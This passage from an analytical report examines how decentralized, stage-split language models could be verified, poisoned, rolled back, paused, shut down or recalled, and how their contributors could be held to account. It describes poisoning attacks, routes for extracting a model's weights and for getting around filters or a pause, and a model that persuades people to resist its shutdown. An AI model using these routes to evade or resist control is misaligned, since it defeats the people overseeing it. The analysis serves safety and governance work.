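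Their assumptions also fit poorly with an unextractable model. They require honest first and last stages, an honest majority in every stage, and an initial period with only honest workers. They recommend that the model's owner keep at least one trusted worker in each stage throughout the run, in case volunteers leave, but an owner who does this has all the weights. Instead, several independent organisations could each supply trusted workers for different stages, but they would have to agree not to combine their weights.

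The verifiers also need to be placed where they can inspect the traffic. In the SENTINEL design, all traffic passes through coordinating nodes, as it did in Pluralis-8B but no longer does in Pluralis-13B. Morphing would cause another problem, which Dolatabadi and colleagues do not discuss. Each morph would put the verifiers' running averages out of date, as it does with probes. A verifier that received every T could convert the averages, but it would then know the bridge matrix. Otherwise, it would have to rebuild them after each morph. The averages for activations mostly reflect the last ten or so training steps, so rebuilding them would be quick if the network morphed every hundred steps, but it would give attackers a regular opportunity.

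Decentralized post-training is also vulnerable when participants keep full models and exchange only written answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning of this kind. The scoring rule checked only the format and the final result, so an answer could contain unwanted material and still earn full marks. When one in four participants was dishonest, the honest participants' models learned within about 40 rounds to insert a planted phrase in nearly all their answers. They also learned to import an unnecessary software library in more than half of their programs.

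Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks how probable each answer is under the participant's own model, and the other uses a separate language model to judge it. Together they stopped everything except answers that were correct but needlessly long, which a length limit can handle. The probability check works best when everyone has the same model. A split network has only one model, so it could check an outside worker's answer with a single pass through the stages, which is much faster than generating the answer.

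Participants can exchange adapters instead of answers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that without a central server, each participant sees only the adapters its neighbours send. Methods that look for outliers in the whole group therefore don't apply.

The old method of repeating all the work is worth reconsidering for safety fine-tuning, because halving the speed matters far less for a job ten thousand times smaller than a 40-day training run. Unrelated contributors could hold replicas of each stage, process the same examples and compare their updates, allowing for rounding. This would catch a holder who departed from the agreed procedure, unless the other holders of that stage colluded, but it would not catch harmful examples in the agreed data.

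### Could anyone verify unlearning or a rollback?

Sometimes the aim of fine-tuning is to remove an ability, such as detailed knowledge of a pathogen, which is called unlearning. A model that no longer shows the ability in tests may still have it, only in a form that is harder to elicit. To check, an auditor would want to fine-tune a temporary copy on a few examples and see whether the ability came back, as in the sandbagging experiments described earlier.

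In a split network, outsiders would also need evidence that every replica had installed the change. Replicas can check this among themselves by comparing their outputs on the same activations. Nobody can prove that a holder has deleted the old weights, since copying a file leaves no trace in the model.

An old copy of one stage can undo more of a safety change if the change was confined to that stage. Ersoy's result suggests that training a single stage could be enough to give a model new behaviour. But any holder of that stage who had kept the old weights could reverse the change for all requests that passed through its machine, provided it had applied each later T to the old copy. If the training altered all seven stages, a single holder could restore only one of them, and a full reversal would require old copies of every stage. It therefore seems wiser to spread a safety change over the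 whole model, even when training one stage would be enough. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has measured how much of the old behaviour returns when one stage reverts.

Rolling a model back to an earlier version should be easier to verify than unlearning, because a rollback involves no new training. Proving that unlearning had taken place would require a kind of proof of training work that Long considered unavailable. If the holders published a fingerprint of each stage's weights when they saved them, anyone with access to a stage could confirm that it had loaded the right file, at least until the next morphing step changed the weights. Outsiders could compare the model's answers with answers saved from the earlier version.

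A rollback would have to restore all the stages together, from copies saved between the same two morphing steps. Restoring a single stage would require the bridge matrices on both sides of it, and a network that stored those would lose the protection that morphing provides. Keeping a complete set of matching copies in one place, as Pluralis did with its checkpoints, makes a rollback quick but gives the whole model to whoever controls the storage or steals the set. If each holder keeps only its own stage's copies, no one has the whole model, but the network can return only to a version for which every stage still has a holder with a matching copy.

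## Responding to an incident without a company in charge

Incident response for a dangerous fault in a model has five steps: detecting the fault, assessing how serious it is, containing the harm, correcting the fault, and notifying the people affected. Retraining the model or rolling it back is part of the fourth step.

Published guidance assigns these steps to an organisation. The current guide from the US standards agency NIST is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which notes that recovery from a cyberattack now often takes weeks or months. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies the NIST guide to AI. Its sample plan makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline.

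Suppose a protocol network serves a model in seven stages with ten replicas each, morphs it every 30 seconds, and lets three companies sell access. A researcher discovers that the model, which the network safety-tested only in English, explains how to make a nerve agent if the user phrases the request as a chemistry exam question in Portuguese.

With a closed model, one company could take every step. The last column of the table is inferred from the published design of unextractable models.

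| Step | What it needs | Who could do it in an unextractable protocol model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Readable prompts and answers, or a user's report | The companies selling access and the first-stage holders, each for part of the traffic |
| Assessment | A way to repeat the fault, and records of past use | Anyone can repeat the prompt, but nobody has all the records |
| Containment | Control over requests or answers | The companies selling access, or the holders of the first or last stage |
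| Correction | The weights of every stage | The holders of all seven stages together |
| Notice | Customers' contact details, and authority to speak for the model | Each company for its own customers; nobody for the whole network unless contributors appoint someone |

Several assumptions in the guidance therefore fail. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for advanced AI models, recommends a single clear owner for the process and covers only models whose developer, or another party upstream of the users, controls access. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) relies on containing a system by targeting the infrastructure it runs on, but in a protocol network that infrastructure belongs to dozens of contributors. *AI Security Priorities* calls for separate response plans for providers, deployers and regulators, but someone who holds one stage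 of a model does not clearly fit any of these roles.

### Who can read the prompts and keep records

Long writes that participants would answer requests through a "serving protocol" and leaves the technical details to later work, but the way language models generate text still determines much of who could read what. When a customer sends the exam question, the company selling access receives the text and passes it as tokens to a first-stage node, which turns them into activations. Nodes in the middle stages receive only activations. The last stage calculates probabilities for the next token, and the network feeds the chosen token back to the first stage to generate the one after it. A first-stage node therefore receives the question and nearly all of the answer. A last-stage node also has the answer if it chooses the tokens itself.

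Even the holder of a middle stage might recover some text by buying access, sending their own sentences, and training a program to match the resulting activations to words. Morphing would not prevent this, because the holder of a node that stays in place learns every T at that node's boundaries.

Anyone who can read the text can also save it. If the ten first-stage replicas share the conversations equally, each holder could record about a tenth of them. In Agora, worker nodes keep nothing about a batch after returning their results, so a network built on it would have to add logging. Avraham and colleagues do describe a monitoring service in Agora that regularly saves a list of the nodes present, because the network's own directory drops a node soon after it leaves. With such a list, an investigator could find out who held the first stage on a given day and ask them for their logs.

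Many customers would object to strangers keeping their conversations. The network could have nodes encrypt the logs so that only an appointed investigator could open them, and delete them after, say, a month. Such logs would help investigators assess an incident but not detect one, because detection requires a person or program to read the text as it arrives.

### The first hours and the following weeks

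If the model were closed, the company's staff could repeat the exam question within minutes, add a filter against it, and search the logs for similar requests. By the evening they might know how many people had made one. If the filter did not work, they could switch to an earlier version or withdraw the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework by the chip maker NVIDIA that includes both options. Over the next weeks they would train a correction, test it in other languages and restore full service. In a hypothetical misuse case from O'Brien and colleagues, the company limits prompts per hour and lifts the limit after several months.

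If the weights were open, anyone with a copy could study the fault, so outsiders might find the cause sooner than a single company would. The developer could publish a warning and a corrected version, and companies serving the model could install filters. But people could keep using the old version on their own machines, and nobody would know how many copies existed. O'Brien and colleagues call their proposed restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models.

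For the protocol model, the researcher first has to work out whom to tell. One of the three companies could block the question for its own customers that day, but not for anyone else's.

Next, someone has to establish whether the whole model has the fault or a contributor has altered one replica. If one of a stage's ten replicas is responsible, about a tenth of identical requests should produce the dangerous answer, and 44 repeats give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If nearly every repeat produces it, the fault is probably in the model itself. This test assumes random routing and settings that make the model choose the same words each time. The operator can expel one bad node by not renewing its credential, but a fault in the model itself needs a correction that every replica of the affected stages installs.

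To find out how many people had already asked the question, an investigator would need logs from all three companies, or from all ten first-stage holders. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a response framework that rates AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them. The framework warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend much more than necessary. The network could easily do this, or do too little because each company had seen only a few cases.

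In the following weeks, the holders would have to agree on a correction, train it through the stages, and check that every replica had installed it. This would probably take longer than it would at a company. But afterwards the old version would be much harder to use than an old open-weight model, because a user would need matching old copies of all seven stages.

### Filters, access credentials and limits

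O'Brien and colleagues describe measures short of shutdown: blocking users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its functions, and prohibiting certain uses. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends stricter filters and temporary human review. A company can apply all of these at the single point where requests enter its system, but requests may enter a protocol network at several points.

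A filter is the obvious first measure for the exam question. If only the three companies install it, a contributor with direct access to the first stage can go around it. The first-stage holders can also filter, since they can read both the question and the answer. If nine of the ten do, one request in ten still gets through, and someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of reaching the unfiltered node. If nine of ten last-stage holders also filter answers, a single request has a 1% chance of passing both filters, and ten attempts have about a 10% chance. The network could prevent most of this by sending requests only to nodes that have proved, on test questions, that they run the filter.

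Blocking a user is harder. Long proposes requiring a credential to use the model. Contributors would earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied and could transfer them to customers, but Long does not describe how to cancel one. The network could make credentials expire, or have every first-stage node check a shared list of cancelled ones. With a 24-hour expiry and no such list, a blocked user could keep using the model for up to a day.

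These credentials also serve as payment to contributors, who can sell them. Letting a committee cancel them at will would lower their price, but without any way to cancel them, a known offender would keep access. An offender could also sell a credential before the committee acted, and cancelling it would then punish an innocent buyer. Short suspensions, with reasons and a right of appeal, seem a reasonable compromise, although someone determined to misuse the model could still buy another credential.

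Rate limits have a similar weakness. If each company allowed 20 requests an hour, a customer of all three could send 60 unless the companies shared their customer records. They help against fraud or mass persuasion, which need many answers, but would do little about the nerve agent, because one good answer may be enough.

The holders of a single stage could restrict some functions of a split model. Every stage receives one activation per token, so the holders of any stage's replicas could together limit conversation length without reading the conversations. The last-stage holders could stop customers from training adapters by refusing to calculate the loss. But web browsing and other tools run in the software of the companies selling access, so each company would have to turn them off itself. None of these restrictions would stop the model from answering a short exam question.

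### A vote to pause, and the Ethereum precedent

If the filters fail, the contributors could pause the service while they look for a better solution. Unlike a complete shutdown, a pause leaves the weights in place so that service may resume. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly accepts that a system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely.

Nodes would need a common signal to respond to an incident together. Avraham and colleagues built a similar signal to simulate failures in testing. An operator could write a message into the network's shared directory that made chosen nodes drop out. The same kind of message could make nodes reject customers' requests, although a contributor could edit the software to ignore it.

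It is less clear who should be able to send the signal. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that the industry has no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Managers can improvise when the rules are unclear, but contributors who have never met probably can't, so they would need to agree on thresholds in advance.

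O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of shared authority. Any worker on Toyota's production line could stop it. In vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could order a pause, but restarting required a review. A network could likewise let any of several named people start a 48-hour pause but require a vote to extend it. It should also arrange alternatives for hospitals and other customers who could come to harm without the service. Only the companies selling access could identify those customers.

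The best-known emergency decision by a network of this kind took place on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as one of these programs, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Developers first proposed an update that would block transactions involving the stolen ether, but abandoned it on 28 June after researchers showed that attackers could use it to overload the network.

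The developers then proposed changing the ledger. Holders of only about 5% of all ether took part in an informal vote, and about 87% of the vote, weighted by holdings, favoured the change. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most participants switched to software that moved the money to a new program, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

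The episode is good evidence that a large group without a central authority can carry out an emergency decision, but the same process may be too slow for some AI incidents. Ethereum could take a month to respond because the stolen money was locked, whereas nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent once a model has released them. A quick temporary pause would give a protocol network the time that the fund's rules gave Ethereum.

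The comparison fails when a minority refuses to go along. Each dissenter on Ethereum could have the complete ledger, but dissenters in a protocol network can continue the model only if they hold at least one replica of every stage. Suppose the owner of each of the 70 nodes independently ignores the pause with probability q. The chance that the dissenters hold all seven stages is

[1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]⁷,

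which is about 5% if q is 0.1, 45% if it is 0.2, and 82% if it is 0.3. A small minority would therefore usually fail, unless it had planned ahead and placed a node in every stage. A group that did hold every stage could also assemble the whole model, so a dispute over a pause could end with someone extracting it.

### Going back to an earlier version

*AI Security Priorities* proposes tools that would automatically return a compromised system to a checkpoint known to be safe. For an unextractable model, that checkpoint must be a synchronized snapshot, meaning copies of all the stages saved between the same two morphing steps. If stage three's copy dates from step 100 and stage four's from step 103, the nodes should already have deleted the three transforms needed to join them.

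Taking a synchronized snapshot should be easy. The network could broadcast a step number in advance, and each holder would save its stage immediately after that step. For a model the size of Pluralis-8B, a stage is about 2.5 GB at 16 bits per weight, which a fast drive can write in a few seconds. Service could continue during the save.

Storing the snapshot is the difficult part. It would be a full model if gathered in one place, so each holder would have to keep its own part, and the snapshot may soon become incomplete as contributors leave. The Pluralis-8B run had about 60 contributor nodes active at a time over roughly five weeks. Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures, which implies an average stay of about 3.4 days. If nodes left a ten-replica network at that rate, the chance that every stage still had a holder with its part of the snapshot would be about 97% after three days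 and 13% after a week. This estimate is crude because some departures were brief and people may stay longer in a network that pays them.

The network could instead give newcomers a copy of the snapshot along with their current stage. However, an attacker who kept rejoining could then collect the snapshot one stage at a time, which morphing is meant to prevent.

The holders might be able to get around this by applying every later T to the stored snapshot as well as to the model in service. The old stages would then still fit one another at any given moment, but parts of the snapshot collected at different times would not. This would double the storage for weights but add little computing, because generating the random matrix takes most of the time in a morphing step. Long and colleagues do not propose this method, and nobody appears to have tested it.

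Returning to an earlier version would help with the nerve agent only if a later update had introduced the fault. The network's tests never covered Portuguese, so someone should put the exam question to the old version before the network switches to it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too if it is unclear whether returning to them would solve the problem. If the model learned the chemistry in its original training, every version probably has the fault, and the network would have to rely on filters or a pause until it had trained a correction.

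## Shutting the model down, and recalling it

Suppose the network can't correct the nerve-agent fault. People keep finding ways around the filters, further training doesn't remove the model's knowledge of the chemistry, and most contributors now want to end the model. That could mean three things. If they stop training, the model no longer changes, but people can still use the latest version. If they stop the service, nobody gets any more answers. A recall stops the service and also removes every usable copy of the weights.

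A company that keeps its weights to itself can do all three, but in a protocol network each depends on different people. The last-stage holders can stop training by refusing to calculate the loss, while the model continues to answer questions. Service ends when any stage has no working replica left.

However, a shutdown by emptying a stage may be temporary, because the owners who disconnected still have their files and could reconnect a year later. Morphing would not prevent this. By definition, a morphing step needs the stages on both sides of a boundary, so the boundaries next to an empty stage keep the form they had when its last holder left.

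### The No-Off Problem

Long calls the difficulty of halting a collectively trained model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the approach. A few people in a company can order the servers switched off, but Long writes that a model in a protocol network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online, so "all participants must agree" to withdraw within a short time. Long's worst case is a model that influences people well enough to keep attracting new machines, which it could do without being self-aware. The argument rests on four premises, some much stronger than others.

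The first premise is that nobody can switch the model off alone. This was false of Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis could have stopped by switching off eight machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reported that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, although some projects aimed to be. The premise therefore describes a design goal, and designers could decide to keep the ability to switch a model off.

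Long's second premise is that enough machines will remain. For a model split into stages, which machines remain matters more than how many. If a network has 70 machines and the 10 that hold stage three leave, the other 60 can't answer any questions. So Long's claim that everyone must agree to shut the model down is too strong.

The third premise, that income discourages people from leaving, seems sound and may be understated. Suppose 70 machines share $10 million a year, about $143,000 each. If half of them leave and the network had spare capacity, the other 35 can serve the same customers and earn twice as much. If the network was already busy, they can serve only half the customers and earn about the same as before, unless prices rise. Either way, the departures give the others no financial reason to follow. But graphics processors can do other paid work, so an owner who could earn $120,000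 elsewhere gives up only $23,000 by leaving.

Finally, Long expects newcomers to replace those who leave. Avraham and colleagues put contributors' connections at 200 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, so a newcomer could download a 2.5 GB stage in 20 to 100 seconds. Even with the one-minute wait that morphing requires, the newcomer could start work in under three minutes. If the holders of a stage left one by one over an afternoon, the network could therefore replace each before the next left. But newcomers have to get the weights from a replica or a saved copy, and once every replica and saved copy of a stage is gone, offering more money won't attract a working replacement.

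### How many machines have to leave

Suppose that each machine leaves for good with probability q, independently of the others, and that nobody replaces it or has a saved copy. All R replicas of a given stage then disappear with probability qᴿ, so the service survives with probability

(1 − qᴿ)^S.

This report derives this formula from the definitions of stages and replicas; Long's paper contains no such calculation. The formula is the earlier calculation about contributors who ignore a pause, rewritten in terms of those who leave.

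With seven stages and ten replicas of each, the service has about a 5% chance of surviving if nine in ten machines leave, and a 99.3% chance if only half leave. With a hundred replicas of each stage, it has a 99.98% chance of surviving the loss of nine in ten machines, though with about a tenth of its capacity. The service has an even chance of ending if about 79% of the machines leave a ten-replica network, or if almost 98% leave a hundred-replica one.

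But if the people leaving coordinate, they can end the service by withdrawing every replica of one stage. These replicas form a "stopping group", the smallest group whose departure ends the service. In a seven-stage network, it is a seventh of the machines, however many replicas there are, and with 32 stages it is about 3%.

Long's worry is therefore well founded for a spontaneous walkout, in which contributors leave out of alarm and without a plan. An organised minority could succeed even where such a walkout by a large majority failed.

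### Who could empty a stage

To organise such an exit, the contributors have to know who holds which stage. Long and colleagues propose a network that assigns places at random without revealing to each node which stage it holds. This makes it harder for an attacker to collect all the stages, but also harder for contributors to stop the model. If exactly ten of 70 machines left without knowing their stages, the chance that they made up one complete stage would be about 1 in 57 billion.

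Owners of first-stage and last-stage nodes would know their role from the data they handle. Owners of middle stages could find one another by comparing a few weights saved at the same morphing step, because replicas of the same stage have nearly identical weights. An attacker could use the same comparison to find out which stages it still lacked. Nobody appears to have examined how well the assignment of stages would stay hidden from contributors who cooperated.

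An Authorizer like the one Pluralis runs would make a shutdown much easier, because it assigns the stages and so has a list of who holds each one. Its operator could ask the ten holders of one stage to leave and assign no newcomers to it. If they refused, the operator could expel them by letting their credentials expire. Contributors could edit their software to ignore the expiry, but the service would continue only if enough of them did so to connect all seven stages.

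This amounts to an off switch, which is good for safety but conflicts with the network's promise that nobody has one. Whoever controls the Authorizer could use the switch in a commercial dispute, or a government could demand that they shut down a model it disliked. Someone who stole the list would also know which ten machines to attack.

An independent safety body could also hold all the replicas of one stage. It could then end the service by disconnecting its machines, but it could not run or copy the model with that stage alone. If two bodies each held a different stage, either could stop the model, but if they divided the replicas of one stage between them, both would have to disconnect their machines to stop it. These arrangements follow from how the stages depend on one another, and none of Pluralis' papers proposes them.

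The body would have to supply a seventh of the computing in a seven-stage network with equal stages, and a technical failure on its side would interrupt everyone's income. A thinner stage of one or two layers would need less computing, but others could probably retrain it more easily if the body deleted it. The body would also need machines in several places, because a single fire could otherwise stop the model.

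### Why extra replicas have a price

An operator might add replicas to make the service more reliable. Long and colleagues expect a network to have between 3 and 100 replicas of each stage, and they warn that extraction stays unlikely only while that number is small. The table applies the survival formula and, for the earlier attacker with one node in a thousand, their exact extraction formula. It again assumes a morph every 30 seconds.

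| Stages | Replicas of each stage | Chance of surviving if 90% of machines leave | Chance of extraction in a million steps | Smallest group that can end the service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 10 | 5% | 2 in 100,000 | 14% of machines |
| 7 | 30 | 74% | 3% | 14% of machines |
| 7 | 100 | 99.98% | Almost certain | 14% of machines |
| 14 | 100 | 99.96% | 0.6% | 7% of machines |
| 32 | 100 | 99.9% | Practically zero | 3% of machines |

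With seven stages, a hundred replicas would be a bad choice for safety. Participants would find it very hard to stop the service by leaving without coordination, and the attacker would have a 50% chance of collecting the whole model within about three days. Once the attacker had the whole model, they could run it even if the network were shut down.

Adding stages solves the extraction problem and makes the stopping group a smaller share of the network. It barely helps an uncoordinated walkout when there are a hundred replicas. It also slows the model down, because every word passes through more machines.

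The trade-off depends on where the extra replicas come from. An attacker might have seven machines in a pool of 7,000. If the network grows to a hundred replicas by attracting ten times as many contributors, those seven machines make up only one in 10,000 of the pool, and the chance of extraction is again about 2 in 100,000. The danger increases if the network fills the extra places from the same pool, or if the attacker grows along with the network.

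A network doesn't need a hundred replicas of each stage for ordinary reliability. If it had 32 stages with ten replicas each, and each machine were offline at random a fifth of the time, at least one stage would have no machine online for less than two minutes a year. But replicas also share the work, so a model with many customers may need many more of them, which would make it harder to stop than a less popular one.

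### Stopping the network from outside

Governments may want to stop a model that its contributors want to keep. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized service could make a model harder to stop than an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it for many users takes specialised processors, which are expensive and usually sit in large datacenters, where a government can intervene. Kryś and colleagues write that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

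That argument is good for very large models but weaker for small ones. An open-weight model the size of Pluralis-8B takes about 17 GB and fits on one good gaming graphics card, so closing datacenters would not stop people from using it at home. Kryś and colleagues are also concerned with service at scale rather than recall. If a government closed nine of ten datacenters running an open-weight model, the last one would still have the whole model, whereas the remaining tenth of a staged network might be missing a stage.

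Several controls on computing already exist, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies can refuse service to a customer and often do, but the customer can move to a provider in another country or use privately owned machines. In a network of seven stages with ten replicas of each, a random half of the machines might be in the cloud. If every cloud company cut them off permanently, the model would almost certainly survive, as it would a walkout of that size. If all ten machines of one stage were in the cloud, and the authorities knew which machines they were, disconnecting those ten would be enough to stop the model.

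Avraham and colleagues, who designed Agora, write that training should slow down rather than halt if a jurisdiction revokes cloud contracts on short notice. They give this as a reason to support many kinds of hardware, including consumer graphics cards. This is an aim rather than a test result, and Pluralis-8B could not have met it if all the company's first-stage machines had been in the affected cloud.

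Chips could also contain off switches. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits stop a chip from working unless an authority regularly renews its licence. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough such chips are in use. Even if work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the switches would not help before late 2031. Older chips would still lack them, and many governments would object to a foreign power being able to disable their computers. Power monitoring is available sooner, but it detects large clusters and would probably miss 70 machines in 70 homes.

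### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin's history offers evidence of how a paid network responds when a large country bans it. Bitcoin's participants, called miners, run computers that compete to add entries to a shared ledger and receive new coins in return. Long uses Bitcoin to show that such payment can bring together far more computing than any one organisation owns.

In June 2021, China ordered its Bitcoin miners to stop. The network's total computing power fell by 38% that month, about China's whole share, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). Miners then moved machines abroad. Between the end of April and the end of August, the United States' share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that total computing power had almost fully recovered by late December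 and reached a new record in February 2022.

Mining in China also continued in secret. The country's reported share of global mining was zero in July and August 2021 but about 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that so much capacity appeared in a month. It thinks many miners probably never stopped and hid their location behind foreign internet addresses. The ban was still in place in November 2025, when China had about 14% of global mining, according to Reuters figures in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

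The ban worked quickly but briefly within China, and it did not stop the network. Long's third and fourth premises therefore look realistic. Miners gave up very little of their business, and other countries took in what China had expelled.

A protocol model with seven stages and ten replicas of each would almost always survive a random loss of 38% of its machines. China's share of Bitcoin mining had been much larger in September 2019, at 75.5%, and a sudden random loss of that size would have about a one in three chance of removing every replica of some stage, which would stop the service. Bitcoin doesn't have this weakness, because miners don't depend on one another for missing parts of the ledger. But a contributor who shipped a machine abroad would take its copy of a stage along, so a network that failed in June might be running again by December.

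A protocol model also depends on paying customers, and a ban could drive them away. Bitcoin issues new coins to miners whether or not anybody buys a service from them. The comparison with Bitcoin therefore probably overstates how well an AI network would survive a ban that several large markets enforced together.

### Cutting the connections

Long writes that in the worst case, physically disrupting communication infrastructure may be the only option left. One reason is that better ways of verifying contributors' work, which a network needs for other purposes, would remove one emergency way to halt a training run from outside.

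Vermeer (2025), a researcher at RAND, examines the most extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer asks whether the United States could act quickly and alone against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. The paper covers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue system or remove it. Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable.

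The electromagnetic pulses might not damage computers inside buildings, but they would cripple the power supply people need to respond and could provoke nuclear retaliation. The AI tools remain speculative. Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, and traffic can take other routes if some fail. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks somewhat easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day, and machines that know each other's numerical addresses don't need the system.

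It may still be possible to cut off a protocol network despite these findings. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a datacenter, and suggests they would probably be better where the targets are known. A protocol model could be a good candidate for them because, unlike an ordinary copy on a single server, it cannot work without network connections. With seven stages, its data must cross six boundaries for every word it writes, so blocking all traffic to one stage would stop it from writing.

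An unextractable model would also be less able to spread in the way Vermeer assumes, because copying itself elsewhere would require a matching copy of every stage. If it could influence people as Long fears, it might persuade the stages' holders to provide those copies. Internet providers could still struggle to block a stage if its holders hid their addresses, as the Chinese miners did. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures on a protocol network.

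### Why a recall might succeed

No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as Ansari notes. A protocol model starts from a better position, because no complete copy should exist.

The difference can be large. Suppose 70 people each have a full copy of an open-weight model, and each has a 10% chance of secretly keeping it when asked to delete it. The chance that at least one copy survives is 99.9%. If the model is instead split into seven stages, with ten of the 70 people holding each stage, the chance that the kept files include all seven stages is only about 5%. The people who kept them would also have to find one another and agree to combine their parts. The survival formula for running machines applies to these files too, so adding replicas makes recall harder. With a hundred replicas of each stage, a complete set would almost certainly survive.

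Morphing also helps, because it makes most former contributors' files useless. A recall therefore mostly has to reach the people who hold stages when the network closes, along with anyone who secretly kept enough old transforms to update their copies. The final holders need particular attention because their parts all match.

### What could defeat it

The most obvious obstacle to a recall is a complete set of checkpoints. Pluralis kept one for Pluralis-8B in its own cloud storage, so the company could have restarted the model even if contributors had deleted everything they had. Recalling that model would have been much like recalling a closed one, with Pluralis responsible for deleting its copies. A recall would also have to cover snapshots kept for returning to an earlier version and encrypted copies kept for quorum reconstruction. Measures that make a network easier to audit and repair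 can therefore make a recall harder.

The recall fails if someone has already extracted the model, and perhaps nobody will know, because the attacker only has to save files that the network sent in the normal way. Holders also can't prove that they deleted their files, so a network could never certify that no copy remained.

Deleting only part of the model may also be less effective than it seems. Destroying every copy of one stage breaks the model, but the other six stages still fit together in two groups, one on each side of the gap. Long and colleagues consider an attacker who obtains a large part of a model, leaves it unchanged and trains only what is missing. They do not measure how much training this would take, and their 60% figure is for the much harder case of repairing mismatched parts. Deleting one stage is enough to end the service, but the safest recall would delete all seven.

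Someone could also rebuild the model from scratch, because the code and training data can be public. For today's protocol models, this would be fairly cheap. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3.1 × 10²² operations, which an Nvidia H100 processor working at 40% of its maximum speed would complete in about 22,000 hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $54,000. A run ten thousand times larger would cost about $540 million by the same calculation, and very few organisations could repeat it. The claim that rebuilding is costly therefore applies to the large models Long hopes for, but not to any that Pluralis has trained so far.

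A recall also would not remove what the model had already written, which is true of closed models too. Customers could have saved the model's answers and used them to train another model. Long and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers imitated translation systems this way. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, but a few saved answers about a nerve agent would be dangerous even without a model.

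The table compares what each kind of model requires. The entries for protocol models are inferences from the design and assume that no single operator holds every stage.

| Action | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unextractable protocol model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop training | The company decides | The developer can stop, but others can continue from the published weights | The holders of any one stage withdraw, or the last-stage holders refuse to calculate the loss |
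| Stop service | The company decides | Everyone running a copy has to stop | The holders of any one stage withdraw, and nobody replaces them |
| Recall | The company deletes its copies, provided none has leaked | Practically impossible after people have downloaded the weights | The holders delete their stages and all saved copies, provided nobody has extracted the model |
| What may remain | Customers' saved answers | Usable copies of the model | Customers' saved answers, and public code and data for retraining |

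## Who can be held responsible or ordered to act

If the contributors to a protocol network refuse to shut down the nerve-agent model, or never agree on a vote, a court or regulator could try to compel them. That can work only if someone can receive an order and can change the model by obeying it.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, name two ways that attempts to hold someone responsible for an AI system, or order them to act, can fail. In an accountability gap, the authorities can't identify any person or organisation to address. In an incapacitation gap, they can identify and even imprison someone, but that person can't change or stop the running system. Hu and Rong argue that either gap defeats every law that works by telling someone what to do. That includes licences and safety assessments before release, because someone has to apply for the licence.

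Spore.fun is an extreme case, because its AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents without any human decision. A protocol model is a milder case, because people or companies own all the machines that run it. These owners may be hard to find, but each can switch off the part of the model they hold.

### Four conditions and two runs

Hu and Rong list four conditions for governing by rules addressed to someone. There must be an agent to address (identifiability). Authorities must be able to observe whether the agent complies (detectability). Some governing body must have legitimate authority over the agent (jurisdictional authority). The agent must be able to understand the rule and act on it, and the action must change the system (responsiveness).

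The table applies these conditions to a run with an operator in Pluralis' position and to a hypothetical run without one. The hypothetical run has seven stages with ten replicas each. Its 70 owners use invented names, software admits them automatically, and nobody keeps a full set of checkpoints. Hu and Rong discuss decentralized training only in general terms, so the table's entries are inferences from the published designs.

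| Condition | Run with an operator like Pluralis | Run with no operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiability | Met: a named company runs it | Partly met: companies selling access are easy to find, many node owners are not |
| Detectability | Mostly met: the operator has records of nodes and checkpoints | Partly met: anyone can test the answers, but few can tell who changed a stage |
| Jurisdictional authority | Met where the company is based or does business | Divided among all the countries with nodes |
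| Responsiveness | Met: the operator can stop the run alone | Not met for one owner; met for all the holders of one stage together |

An operator can be a useful recipient of an order even if it does little of the computing. Kryś and colleagues distinguish runs in which one server combines everyone's updates from runs in which an organisation assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. Such an organisation can comply with an order even if it owns none of the processors.

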